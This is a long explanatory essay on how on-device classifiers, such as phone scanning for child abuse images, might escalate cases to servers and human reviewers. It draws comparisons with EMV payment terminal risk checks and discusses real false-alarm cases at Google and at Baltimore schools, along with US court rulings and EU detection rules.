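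### Noticing drift without seeing the pictures

Calibration can become outdated after release because the software changes or because people start taking different pictures. The phone can detect a software change by running a fixed set of harmless test images after each update and comparing the scores with stored values. This test uses no user data and would have caught the Qualcomm failure at once, but it can't detect a change in what people photograph.

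For that, the company could collect counts instead of pictures. Each phone could report how many items fell in each score range, adding random noise to hide its owner's result. Suppose each phone reports once a week whether it flagged anything. It gives the true answer with a probability of one half, and otherwise picks yes or no at random with equal odds. A yes then reveals little about the owner, but the company can still estimate the share of phones that flagged something.

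With a million phones, the noise typically shifts the weekly estimate by about 0.09 percentage points. The company would easily notice a rise from 0.1% to 1% of phones, but an apparent rise from 0.1% to 0.2% could easily be chance.

Even an exact count wouldn't show whether flags rose because there were more prohibited items or because the model misclassifies a new kind of permitted picture. If reviewers already check escalated cases, the share they reject helps to distinguish the two, but it doesn't cover items below the threshold. To estimate misses, the company needs labelled examples from volunteers or another lawful source, and volunteers' photos may not resemble everyone else's.

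### Inputs built to fool the model

Calibration describes how often items with a given score are harmful in a particular population, and an attacker can change that population. Suppose 100 ordinary items score 0.99 and 99 of them are harmful. If an attacker adds 900 harmless pictures crafted to get the same score, only 99 of the 1,000 items, or about 10%, are harmful.

A conformal cutoff fails for the same reason. Its guarantee assumes that new harmless items resemble the tested ones. Even if the false positive rate is one in a million for ordinary pictures, a harmless picture crafted to cross the cutoff will trigger a flag every time.

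## Payment terminals as a worked example

Attackers can craft inputs that defeat even a well-calibrated classifier, so a local device also needs limits that hold when people know exactly how it works. A shop payment terminal, for example, may approve a small purchase offline, but it normally has to check larger purchases, and a random share of small ones, with the customer's bank.

Terminals follow EMV, the chip-card standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. *SoK: Attacks on Modern Card Payments* (Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of EMV cards at 12.8 billion. The terminal compares amounts and counters with fixed limits rather than scoring purchases with a trained model, so anyone with the specification can follow a decision from start to finish.

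The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and the acquirer is the bank that handles the shop's payments. In an online authorisation, the terminal sends the purchase details through the acquirer and a payment network, such as Visa, to the issuer. The issuer can then refuse if the account is empty or the customer has reported the card stolen. In an offline authorisation, the terminal and the card's chip complete the purchase without contacting the issuer, which finds out later.

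### Floor limits, random checks and counters

EMVCo, the consortium of card companies that maintains the EMV standard, describes three terminal risk management checks in its *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022).

The floor limit is an amount set by the payment network. If a purchase equals or exceeds it, the terminal records this, which normally leads to an online request. A customer could try to avoid a floor limit of 100 by splitting a purchase of 150 into two payments of 75. To prevent this, the terminal may keep a short log of approved payments. It looks up the most recent payment with the same card and adds the two amounts, and the total of 150 exceeds the limit.

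The log is optional and doesn't include purchases at other shops. The terminal also adds only the most recent logged payment to the current one, so if the log stores each amount separately, three payments of 40 would pass even though they total 120.

The terminal also picks some purchases below the floor limit at random and marks them for an online check. The network sets a threshold, a target percentage for purchases below the threshold, and a maximum percentage for purchases just below the floor limit. Between the threshold and the floor limit, the percentage rises in a straight line:

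factor = (amount − threshold) / (floor limit − threshold)

percentage = target + factor × (maximum − target)

Suppose the floor limit is 100, the threshold is 40, the target is 20% and the maximum is 60%. For a purchase of 70, the factor is 30/60, or 0.5, and the percentage is 20 + 0.5 × 40, or 40%. The terminal draws a whole number from 1 to 99 and selects the purchase if the number is 40 or lower. (The exact chance is therefore 40 in 99, or 40.4%.)

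Without the random draw, a thief who knew the floor limit could pay 99 in one shop after another, and this check would never send a purchase to the issuer. With it, the thief can know every setting and still not know which purchase will go online. If the owner has already reported the card stolen, the first online request should end the spending. The table shows how far the thief would get with purchases of different sizes if random selection were the only obstacle:

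| Each purchase | Chance of an online check | Chance that ten in a row stay offline | Average total approved before the first online check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 20% | 1 in 10 | 154 |
| 70 | 40% | 1 in 180 | 103 |
| 99 | 60% | 1 in 8,600 | 67 |

The thief does best by keeping each purchase just below the threshold, but this takes more visits to more tills and yields a modest total. Raising the 20% target would reduce that total but would also send more honest customers' small purchases online.

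The remaining check, velocity checking, limits how many purchases in a row can stay offline. The chip stores a count of its transactions and the value of that count when it last went online. It may also store a lower and an upper limit set by the issuer. Suppose the count is 58, its value at the last online transaction was 52, and the limits are 5 and 10. The difference of 6 exceeds the lower limit, so the terminal should try to go online. If it can't, it may still approve purchases offline until the difference exceeds 10. A successful online transaction in which the chip verifies the issuer's reply resets the difference to zero.

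If the terminal can't read the two counts, it records both limits as exceeded. But if the card doesn't contain both limits, the terminal skips the check. The card keeps the counts as it moves from shop to shop, so velocity checking covers some of what a single terminal's log can't.

### From recorded results to a decision

None of these checks approves or refuses a purchase. The terminal records each result as a bit in a field called the Terminal Verification Results, which also records other problems, such as a failed check of the card's digital signature. The terminal then compares the field with three pairs of action codes. In each pair, the issuer supplies one code, stored on the card, and the acquirer supplies the other, stored in the terminal.

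The codes have one bit for each possible result. A 1 in a denial code means that the result should cause an immediate refusal, and a 1 in an online code means that it should cause an online request. The default codes apply when the terminal should go online but can't, and a 1 there means refusal. Here is an invented set, with each pair of codes combined:

| Recorded result | Denial | Online | Default |
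|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check failed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor limit reached | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Selected at random | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower offline limit exceeded | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper offline limit exceeded | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The terminal checks the denial codes before the online codes. A 1 in either the issuer's or the acquirer's code is enough for a match, so neither bank can cancel a restriction the other has set. If no recorded result matches a denial or online code, the terminal proceeds towards offline approval.

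A missing code also has a defined meaning. If the card has no online or default code from its issuer, the terminal treats every bit as 1. Any recorded problem then sends the purchase online, and the terminal refuses it if the connection fails. The terminal treats a missing acquirer code as all zeros. EMVCo strongly recommends that acquirers at least set the online and default bits for failed or missing card authentication. Otherwise a criminal could make a card whose issuer codes were all zeros, and terminals would approve all its purchases offline.

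EMVCo makes no such recommendation for the denial code, and Hofmeier and colleagues cite experiments in which many terminals left that code's bit for a failed signature check at zero. This let researchers bypass the PIN on Mastercard cards by making the signature check fail and then altering the card's list of ways to verify its owner. Contacting the issuer online didn't reliably expose the change, because the code that the issuer verifies doesn't cover that list. Setting the denial bit to 1 would stop the attack, but terminals might then also refuse some honest customers whose cards fail the check for another reason.

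In any design that relies on escalation, a server or reviewer can correct a local mistake only if the evidence they receive reveals it.

### The card can be stricter than the terminal

The terminal's decision is only preliminary. It sends the card a command that requests one of three cryptograms, which are short codes that the chip computes from the purchase details with a secret key it shares with the issuer. Each corresponds to an outcome:

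- Offline decline: the sale ends without any contact with the issuer.
- Online request: the terminal forwards the cryptogram to the issuer, which approves or refuses the purchase.
- Offline approval: the shop hands over the goods, and the terminal stores the transaction to send later.

The chip can run its own risk checks before it replies, and its reply can be stricter than the terminal's request but never more lenient. If the terminal requests an offline approval, the chip may return an online request or a decline instead. If the terminal requests an online authorisation, the chip can decline but can't turn the request into an offline approval.

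EMVCo leaves the chip's checks to each issuer. An issuer might, for example, program the chip to add up the money spent offline and refuse offline purchases once the total passes a limit. The terminal couldn't do this alone, since it has no record of what the customer spent elsewhere.

A phone classifier could follow the same rule. A second model on the phone could send a case to the server after the first model had cleared it, but no local model could take a consequential step that required the server's agreement. The drawback would be more escalations, because a false alarm from either model would be enough to cause one.

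### One purchase during a network failure

Suppose a customer buys groceries for 70 with the settings above. The card's counts differ by 6, and the terminal draws the number 33.

1. The purchase is below the floor limit, so that bit stays 0.
2. Because 33 is below 40, the terminal records that it selected the purchase at random.
3. Because 6 is above the card's lower limit of 5, it records that too. The upper limit of 10 isn't exceeded.
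4. Neither recorded result matches the denial codes, but both match the online codes. The terminal requests an online cryptogram, and the card returns one.
5. The terminal tries to reach the issuer and gets no reply.
6. It compares the same results with the default codes, which contain a 0 for both, and requests an offline approval.
7. The card can still decline. In this case it approves, and the terminal stores the transaction until the connection returns.

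If the customer had spent 120, the floor limit's default bit would have caused a refusal at step 6. The same would have happened with a purchase of 70 if the card's counts had differed by 11.

The default codes need as much thought as the limits, because random selection is a good reason to ask the issuer about a purchase but a poor reason to refuse it. Suppose the card had no default code from its issuer, so that every bit counted as 1, and the only recorded result was the random selection. During an outage, the terminal would refuse any purchase for which it drew a low number, which would happen to about 40% of customers spending 70.

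Some terminals have no offline authority at all. EMVCo allows an online-only terminal that can't connect to skip the default codes and decline.

### Who pays for a wrong approval

The loss from an offline approval falls on the issuer or the shop, depending on the payment network's rules and on what went wrong. Under Sweden's rules for outages, the issuer bears the risk of a payment that the chip approves offline, up to the floor limit. Hofmeier and colleagues warn that when a shop accepts a payment offline, the issuer may refuse it after the customer has left with the goods.

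In *The EMV Standard*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020) found an attack that would cause this. They built a formal model of the payment protocol and used a program called Tamarin to search it for sequences of messages that break a security requirement. One requirement was that the bank accept every transaction the terminal accepts. Tamarin found a violation in low-value contactless payments, for both Visa and Mastercard, when the card used either of two older methods of offline authentication.

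A dishonest customer would place a device between their own card and the terminal to alter the card's cryptogram before it reaches the terminal. The terminal can't detect this because it doesn't have the secret key, and the older methods don't include the cryptogram in the card's signature. The terminal would therefore approve the sale. The issuer would later find the cryptogram invalid and refuse to pay, so the customer would keep the goods without being charged.

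The remedy is a newer method, Combined DDA/Application Cryptogram, in which the card's signature also covers the cryptogram, so the terminal can detect the change before it approves the sale. Hofmeier and colleagues report that Basin and colleagues also produced machine-checked proofs that some alternative configurations are secure.

Nobody tested the attack in a shop, because it would have defrauded the shopkeeper. The analysis proves a weakness in the protocol, but it doesn't show how many real terminals would accept such a payment. Each payment is also small, so someone would have to repeat the fraud many times to steal much.

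### Zero floor limits and longer outages

A payment network can withdraw most of a terminal's offline authority by setting the floor limit to zero. Every purchase then reaches the limit and, with the usual online codes, goes to the issuer. This setting is attractive where connections are reliable, because the issuer can catch stolen cards and empty accounts at once and the shop gets a firm answer. But if the default code for the floor limit is 1, the terminal has to refuse every sale when the connection fails.

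People who rely on cards may then be unable to buy food. Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* described offline payment in Sweden as limited, and impossible with contactless cards and phone wallets. A power cut in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 left an estimated 55 million people unable to pay digitally, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard mandates offline payments in Europe*.

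The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, began work on the problem with banks, card networks and shops in autumn 2024. They agreed on a plan in October 2025, which the Riksbank published as *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025). It took effect on 1 July 2026, as the Riksbank announced in *Offline card payments* (2026). The main limits are:

- Each offline purchase can be at least 2,000 kronor (about €200) at the issuer's risk, because the agreement asks the card networks to set the floor limit no lower than that.
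- The chip also has a cumulative limit, which should at least cover a household's essential purchases for a week. An online authorisation resets it.
- The arrangement is designed for disruptions of up to seven days, and shops need enough storage to keep their offline transactions for that long.
- It covers food, medicines and fuel, with fuel available only at staffed stations.
- Customers need a physical card and its PIN. Contactless payments don't work.

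The plan applies to most Visa and Mastercard cards that the seven participating issuers have given to adults. Offline payment can overdraw an account, so the plan excludes customers whose banks don't allow overdrafts, mostly people under 18. For older cards with lower limits, issuers can either replace the card or update its chip by sending it commands through a terminal.

The plan also requires terminals to try an online authorisation before they allow an offline one, so every purchase goes to the issuer when the network works. The floor limit therefore caps what the terminal and card can approve after the online attempt fails, rather than determining which purchases go to the issuer, as it did in the grocery example.

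Random selection adds nothing under this rule, because every purchase already goes online when the network works and none can during an outage. A thief who has both the card and the PIN can therefore keep buying during an outage until the chip reaches its cumulative limit. If that limit were 3,000 kronor, the thief could make purchases of 2,000 and 1,000 in any two shops before the chip declined the next one.

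The Riksbank has accepted this risk because refusing honest customers also does harm. If one offline purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent and each is for 2,000 kronor, approving a purchase costs the issuer 2 kronor on average. Someone who can't buy medicine during a week-long outage could easily suffer more than that. The tradeoff is different under normal conditions, because the terminal can check with the issuer and avoid most of the losses from both fraud and wrongly refused purchases.

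Several other countries are making similar changes. Iceland's central bank introduced offline payments of up to 50,000 krónur per card, again with a physical card and PIN, and cardholders could activate them from 1 July 2026 (RegAlert, 2026). Switzerland plans to introduce offline card payments for essential goods by the end of 2027, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Offline card payments soon to be possible in Switzerland*.

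Denmark is testing a system that would go further, accepting phone wallets such as Apple Pay as well as cards during outages of up to seven days, according to The Paypers' *Danmarks Nationalbank plans emergency backup bank*. The Danish central bank expects the system to be fully working in grocery chains and pharmacies by the end of 2026. In Sweden, the Riksbank is studying whether Swish, a popular phone payment service, could also work offline.

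The Paypers reports that Mastercard will require offline capability on all new cards in Europe from February 2027 and on new and replacement terminals by May 2027. The cardholder's bank will set the limit for each offline purchase, up to €200. Mastercard says that many card payments continued during a technical outage in Denmark in spring 2026, and that shops with generators could take cards during a storm in Latvia. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't include the amount lost to fraud or unpaid purchases.

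In a survey of 25 central banks by the think tank OMFIF and the security company Giesecke+Devrient, only 8% said that offline payments would be widely available if the main payment systems failed for a day. The rest were evenly split between those with limited offline payments and those with none, according to UA.News' *Over 70% of central banks concerned about payment disruptions*.

### Where the comparison with accusations fails

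The Swedish banks could give terminals more authority because they knew roughly how much a mistake could cost. They could limit the loss on each purchase and each card, and decide in advance who would pay. If a terminal approves a fraudulent purchase, the bank can refund the cardholder, and an honest customer who is refused can try another card or pay in cash.

None of this works for an accusation. A photo scanner could be limited to reporting each person at most once a week, but a false report to the police would be just as harmful. There is no equivalent of the 2,000-krona limit for losing a job or having the police search your home, and a refund can't reverse either.

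Escalation also intrudes less on privacy in a payment system. The issuer eventually receives the details of every card purchase, including those the terminal approved offline, so an online check mainly means that it gets them sooner. A terminal can therefore send a random 20% of small purchases online, whereas it would be intolerable for a phone to send 20% of its owner's harmless photos to a server.

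The two cases also differ in who controls the device. A shop customer who might be cheating doesn't own the terminal and can't easily change its limits or its random draw, whereas a phone's owner can try to alter the software that checks their photos. EMVCo exempts terminals under the cardholder's control from having to support terminal risk management.

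## What human and server review adds, and where it fails

A second check on a classifier's output is useful only if it has information the classifier lacked, or at least tends to make different mistakes. The reviewer also needs the power to stop the action and enough time to judge the case. Few checks on a classifier work as well as the one a payment terminal makes with the card issuer. The issuer can tell the terminal things it couldn't work out itself, such as whether the customer has reported the card stolen, and a refusal ends the sale while the customer is still at the till.

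### What a server can add

If the server runs the phone's own model on the same picture, it will normally give the same score and repeat any mistake. Rerunning the model still exposes a phone that sends false scores, and a full-precision copy can correct errors that compression introduced. But compression to 8 bits changed only about 4% of ResNet-50's answers in Rane's tests, so the two copies would probably agree about most of the beach photos that the phone wrongly flagged.

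Running a second copy of the phone's model on the server also doesn't help against an attacker who has extracted that model, because a picture that fools one copy will usually fool the other. A different model that never leaves the server is harder to fool, which is why Apple planned to keep its second hash on its servers. But that model can still make the same mistakes as the phone's model on unmanipulated pictures if developers trained both on similar photographs.

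Context can correct some of those mistakes. Server review that includes the recipient and the message text might show that a parent had sent a picture to a clinic. But the company then has to read more of an innocent person's messages to clear that person. It could instead ask the owner for an explanation before closing the account, which would let an honest parent name the clinic. Some offenders would lie, and asking would give them a chance to delete evidence, so the company would need to preserve a copy first.

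### Eight thousand hours of looking

The phone check in the earlier example wrongly flagged 960,000 pictures a year. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 8,000 hours, or the working year of four or five people. A company that handles 9.6 billion items can afford to hire them. The reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the innocent pictures, they would produce 9,600 false accusations. Even if they also confirmed all 23,400 correctly flagged pictures, 29% of the pictures they confirmed would be innocent.

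A reviewer may be able to recognise a family at the beach in thirty seconds, but finding out why a parent photographed a rash takes longer. Spending ten minutes on every wrongly flagged picture would take 160,000 hours, the work of about 90 people. If reviewers took a quick look at everything and spent ten minutes only on the most doubtful 5%, the slower work would add 8,000 hours.

A second reviewer needs even less time, because that person sees only the 33,000 pictures the first one confirmed, which takes 275 hours. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, they both wrongly confirm only 96 innocent pictures. If the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, they both wrongly confirm 4,800, and 17% of the final accusations are false.

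Some schools already have workloads of this size. Baltimore's city school system uses Evolv scanners to screen people entering 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports 14,000 entries each morning, roughly 30% of which trigger an alert, nearly always for something like a laptop or a drink container. That is 4,200 alerts a day, or about 750,000 over a 180-day school year. School officials said the scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in part of the next. Staff have to clear an average of about 155 alerts per school every morning, with little reason to expect that any of them will be for a weapon.

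### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, even when other evidence contradicts it. A small amount can undo most of the benefit of a careful reviewer. Suppose a reviewer who really looks at a picture wrongly confirms one innocent picture in 1,000, but sometimes accepts the flag without looking. If *d* is the share of pictures they accept in this way, their overall rate of wrong confirmations is:

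*v* = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.001

The reviewer wrongly confirms 960 of the 960,000 pictures when *d* is zero, and about 10,550 when *d* is 1%. Lapses of attention on one picture in 100 therefore cause about ten times as many false accusations as the reviewer's honest misjudgements.

A company can't detect such lapses by counting how often its reviewers agree with the software. Google's reviewers confirmed 99.5% of its EU hash matches in 2024, and someone who confirmed every match without looking would have had almost the same record. Where nearly all alerts are false, as with the school scanners, someone who dismissed every alert would also look accurate until a real weapon arrived.

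The company can measure the lapses directly by slipping pictures it knows to be innocent into the queue and counting how many the reviewer confirms. If a reviewer clears 299 of them without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer's rate of wrong confirmations is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 test pictures, or 25 hours of the reviewer's time. The test pictures have to be as difficult as the software's real false alarms, because a reviewer who easily clears holiday snaps may still wrongly confirm medical photos.

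Blind review addresses the bias itself by hiding both the score and whether the software flagged the picture. If the queue contains only flagged pictures, the reviewer knows that each one was flagged even without seeing a score. The company therefore has to mix in unflagged pictures, preferably from volunteers or a photo library so that it doesn't expose more customers' pictures. Adding one unflagged picture for each flagged one would double the 8,000 hours of review. The method works better for a second reviewer, whose queue is much shorter. Mixing in 33,000 pictures that the first reviewer had rejected would add 275 hours, and the second reviewer could no longer assume that a colleague had already said yes.

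None of these methods helps if the picture doesn't contain the information that would clear its owner.

### A photograph for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the press called Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photos to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment, according to *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Gizmodo reports that Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photos, and that it reported him to NCMEC, which passed the case to law enforcement.

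Google told reporters that it uses both hash matching and artificial intelligence to find abuse images. A new photograph was very unlikely to match a database of known ones, so a machine-learning classifier presumably flagged it. The classifier may have worked roughly as its developers intended by picking out a picture of a naked child for someone to examine.

Human review was the first step that failed. Google's head of child safety operations said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. Paediatricians train these reviewers to look for such signs, but according to TechSpot, Google doesn't consult medical experts about individual cases. The reviewers saw the same photos as the classifier, without the nurse's request. A second reviewer with only those photos might well have reached the same conclusion.

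Mark's appeal gave him a chance to supply the missing information. According to the *New York Times* account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Google refused the appeal within days and gave no further explanation. By then, Google's reviewers had also flagged a video. Because Google had closed the account before the appeal, even a successful one would only have ended the harm sooner.

The police correctly cleared Mark, but their investigation was highly intrusive. Within a week of the photos, an investigator had sought his searches, location history, messages, documents, photos and videos from Google, according to the *Times* passage that Slashdot quotes. Mark learned of this ten months later, when a letter arrived. Google still refused to restore his account after the police cleared him. The police had enough information to clear him but no power over the account, which was controlled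 by people at Google who had only the pictures.

Something similar happened to a father in Houston, who lost his account after photographing his son at a paediatrician's request. His phone had backed up the pictures to Google automatically. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* quotes a later *Times* article as saying that in both cases human moderators agreed with the algorithm and the police found no crime. The cases show that Google's reviewers can repeat this mistake when they lack the medical context, though two cases are too few to establish how often it happens.

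### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, police responded to a false gun alert even though reviewers had caught the mistake. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for guns. According to *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026), the company's monitoring staff check alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school. On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating crisps with friends after football practice.

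The timeline below comes mostly from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update*. The company's review and the dispatch time come from the complaint in the four students' November 2026 lawsuit, as summarised in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Looked at an image and approved the alert |
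| 7:04 | Omnilert's system | Sent the alert to the district and the police |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The school's principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch | Sent officers |
| 7:23 | First officer | Arrived to look for a suspicious person with a weapon |

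According to the complaint, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. No court has yet ruled on the students' claims.

Omnilert's staff were the first people to misjudge the image. A company spokesperson said that it closely resembled a gun and that staff had verified and forwarded it "within seconds", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The district's reviewers took a minute or two and reached the right answer. They may also have had better evidence, since Omnilert's notifications can include video.

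The complaint also says the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. But an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to notify the police, The Baltimore Banner reports. Alerts rated 90% may have been right more often than the rest, and a correctly detected gun on an armed officer's belt wouldn't need a police response either. Still, a reviewer who read the rating as a 90% chance of a dangerous gun would probably have been badly misled.

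The decisive failure came after the cancellation. Omnilert had sent the alert to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police, and the principal could act on it without the reviewers' agreement. She opened the link in a text message and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The principal said she noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

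The alert also lost information on its way to the officers. The principal's message said that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which cites Ars Technica, but the first officer was responding to a report of a person with one. In Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, a lawyer for the students says that people had "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". Automation bias may have played a part, but the principal apparently had doubts and reported the alert anyway. Even a small chance of a gun at a school is a strong reason to call the police.

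Sending the alert to more people made this kind of failure more likely. Adding reviewers reduces false alarms only if all of them have to agree. If any one of 15 recipients can summon the police, and each has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance that at least one will is 14%. With five recipients, it falls to about 5%. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, move staff from text messages to Omnilert's app and hold training twice a year.

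Training might have helped. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it gave the investigators no attendance records. Even so, a procedure that depends on a worried principal noticing a text message will probably fail again. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes on its *Omnilert* page that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. It also wants officers to know when a call began with an AI alert, and designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That last rule should cover only the alert itself, because a principal who sees a gun through the window has new evidence and should call the police at once.

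Both the district and the company pointed to human review when they defended the system. The superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", because its job was to raise an alert for people to check. That describes the software fairly, and without the reviewers nobody would have cancelled the alert. But the same defence could be made at almost any error rate, since it makes people responsible for every false alarm once the software has sent it. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false alerts a day. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of them, armed police would respond to a harmless student about 44 times a year. A district that relies on review therefore needs to publish the error rates of both its reviewers and its software.

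### Matches that nobody had looked at

In the Google and Baltimore cases, people reviewed the software's output. In 2015 Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to hashes of images that Google employees had earlier classified as child sexual abuse, and it reported him to NCMEC before anyone had looked at his files. NCMEC forwarded the attachments unopened to an investigative unit in San Diego, where an agent opened them without a warrant. He then used descriptions of the pictures to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

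The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. The police may repeat a search that a company has already done without getting a warrant, as long as they go no further. In *United States v. Wilson*, prosecutors argued that the agent had only repeated Google's search. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument and vacated Wilson's conviction (Berzon, 2021).

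Berzon's main reason was that the agent had learned something new. Google reported a category for the images and said they matched ones an employee had previously seen, but nobody could say what Wilson's own attachments showed. Inside Privacy quotes the court's description of a "large gap" between the report and what the agent learned by looking. The prosecutors also hadn't proved that the attachments were exact duplicates of the earlier images, and according to the record, Google had kept only the hashes. The privacy group EPIC (2021) had told the court that prosecutors never showed that Google's matching was reliable. Berzon added that even an exact duplicate wouldn't have settled the matter, because an employee who looks at one person's picture hasn't searched another person's email.

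The software's matches were correct. Police found the same four images on a thumb drive at Wilson's home, along with thousands of others. But the court held that an accurate match could not stand in for a person's examination of the file. Google could still file reports automatically after the ruling, so its matching software kept the highest level of authority, reporting a person without anyone's agreement. However, the police now needed a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company had viewed.

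A warrant adds review by a judge, who can refuse it. The judge doesn't have to look at the picture, but needs evidence that the match is probably right. The San Diego agent told the judge nothing about how Google identified the images and relied on his own description of them. Without that description, he would have had to explain the matching, and its error rate would have become useful evidence.

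Courts disagree about this. A California appeals court had found the agent's search of the same four images lawful in 2020, but in 2026 the Fourth Circuit sided with the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Lowers*. Wallentine's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet* explains that Google had flagged 156 files in an account and that a detective opened at least three that nobody at Google or NCMEC had viewed. The court ruled that this was an unconstitutional search but upheld the conviction, because seven months, a confession and the suspect's consent to later searches separated the unlawful search from the evidence at trial.

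The *Wilson* rule also makes review by a company less clearly good for the person under suspicion. An employee reviewing a flagged file can reject a false match before it reaches the police. But if the employee confirms the match, correctly or not, the police can generally look at that file without a warrant. US law gives the company a reason to confirm doubtful cases, since it can be fined for knowingly failing to report an apparent offence, while most of the harm from a false report falls on the customer.

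## Human confirmation in EU rules on child sexual abuse detection

In the United States, a company can report a matched picture that no employee has looked at. The European Union also allows this for copies of known abuse images, but requires a person to confirm anything new before the company reports it.

This rule is part of a temporary law that lets companies choose to scan messages and email for child sexual abuse. People call it "Chat Control", a name they also use for a permanent law that the European Commission proposed in May 2022. The permanent law could also force companies to scan, and was still under negotiation in early December 2026.

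Companies need permission to scan messages because the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects their confidentiality, and since 21 December 2020 the directive has covered messaging apps and webmail. Regulation 2021/1232 made an exception for voluntary scanning but expired on 3 April 2026. Its replacement, Regulation 2026/1881, took effect on 31 July and applies until 3 April 2028. Both regulations cover only communication services, so neither would govern a scan of stored photos like the one Apple planned for iCloud Photos.

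### Which reports need a person first

The new regulation, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), sets two duties for companies. For all scanning, they must ensure human oversight of the software and, "where necessary", human intervention. A stricter duty applies only to new material and solicitation of children, also called grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. Companies may not report new material or grooming to the police or a child-protection organisation "without prior human confirmation".

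| Finding | Usual method | Human role before a report |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a known abuse image | Hash match | General oversight, with intervention where necessary |
| New image or video | Classifier | A person must confirm it |
| Grooming | Software that looks for suspicious patterns in text or traffic data | A person must confirm it |

Some press accounts describe a broader duty. According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, a human must verify every suspected case before a company forwards it. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* (2026) rejects that claim as too broad. The Polish edition of the Official Journal, *Rozporządzenie Parlamentu Europejskiego i Rady (UE) 2026/1881* (2026), supports Kosmo because it limits the duty to the same two categories as the English text.

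The broader reading doesn't follow from another clause, which requires companies to report every "reasoned and verified suspicion" without delay. That clause doesn't forbid them to report other suspicions, or require a person to do the verifying. The regulation's preamble also describes hash matching as a process in which a hit leads to a report, without mentioning a human check.

The narrower duty requires human review where the software seems to make more mistakes. In the companies' published figures, Google's reviewers rejected few hash matches, while Yubo's moderators dismissed a far larger share of flags for new images and grooming. But if Google had reported every match automatically, as the law allows, it would also have reported the few that its reviewers rejected.

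The preamble calls a hash "unique", but unrelated photos occasionally share a perceptual hash. On a literal reading, an innocent photo that falsely matches is material that nobody has identified as abuse, so a company that reports it unseen may have broken the stricter rule, and couldn't know this without looking at the photo. If a court accepted that reading, a cautious company would have to check every match, though the preamble suggests the legislators didn't intend this.

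### What the confirmation rule leaves out

For new images and grooming, the rule prevents the classifier from reporting anyone on its own. An employee has to look at the material first, which also protects people from being reported over harmless pictures that somebody has crafted to get a high score.

However, the rule applies only to reports. The regulation also lets companies remove material, and it lists blocking an account among the purposes for which they may keep data about a suspected case. It doesn't require a person to confirm either step first, so a classifier could block an account on its own, although the general duty of oversight and the EU's data protection law might prevent that. A company that blocks an account must tell the user how to complain to the company or a supervisory authority, and that they can go to court. The user may therefore get a human review only after losing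 the account.

The regulation also doesn't define confirmation. It sets no minimum time for looking at a picture, no training requirement and no rule about whether the reviewer may see the classifier's score. Google could have followed the EU rule and still reported Mark, the father in San Francisco, because its reviewers had looked at his photos.

The limit on errors is similarly vague. Companies must keep the error rate as low as possible and promptly correct the consequences of mistakes, but the regulation sets no maximum. They must also publish the number and share of false positives for each technology, starting by 1 February 2027. The Commission must design a standard form for these reports. If the form defines a false positive precisely, it could end the confusion that arose when Google counted rejected flags and Meta counted successful appeals.

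### What staff still read

A person has to look at flagged material to confirm it, so the rule reduces false reports by exposing private messages to company staff. If all 44 files that LinkedIn's reviewers rejected in late 2021 came from private messages, the review protected the senders from false reports, but it also let reviewers see 44 private files that weren't CSAM.

Checking for grooming can be more intrusive than checking a picture. "Are you home alone?" might come from an abuser or from an aunt about to drop off a present. To tell the difference, a reviewer may need to read weeks of conversation.

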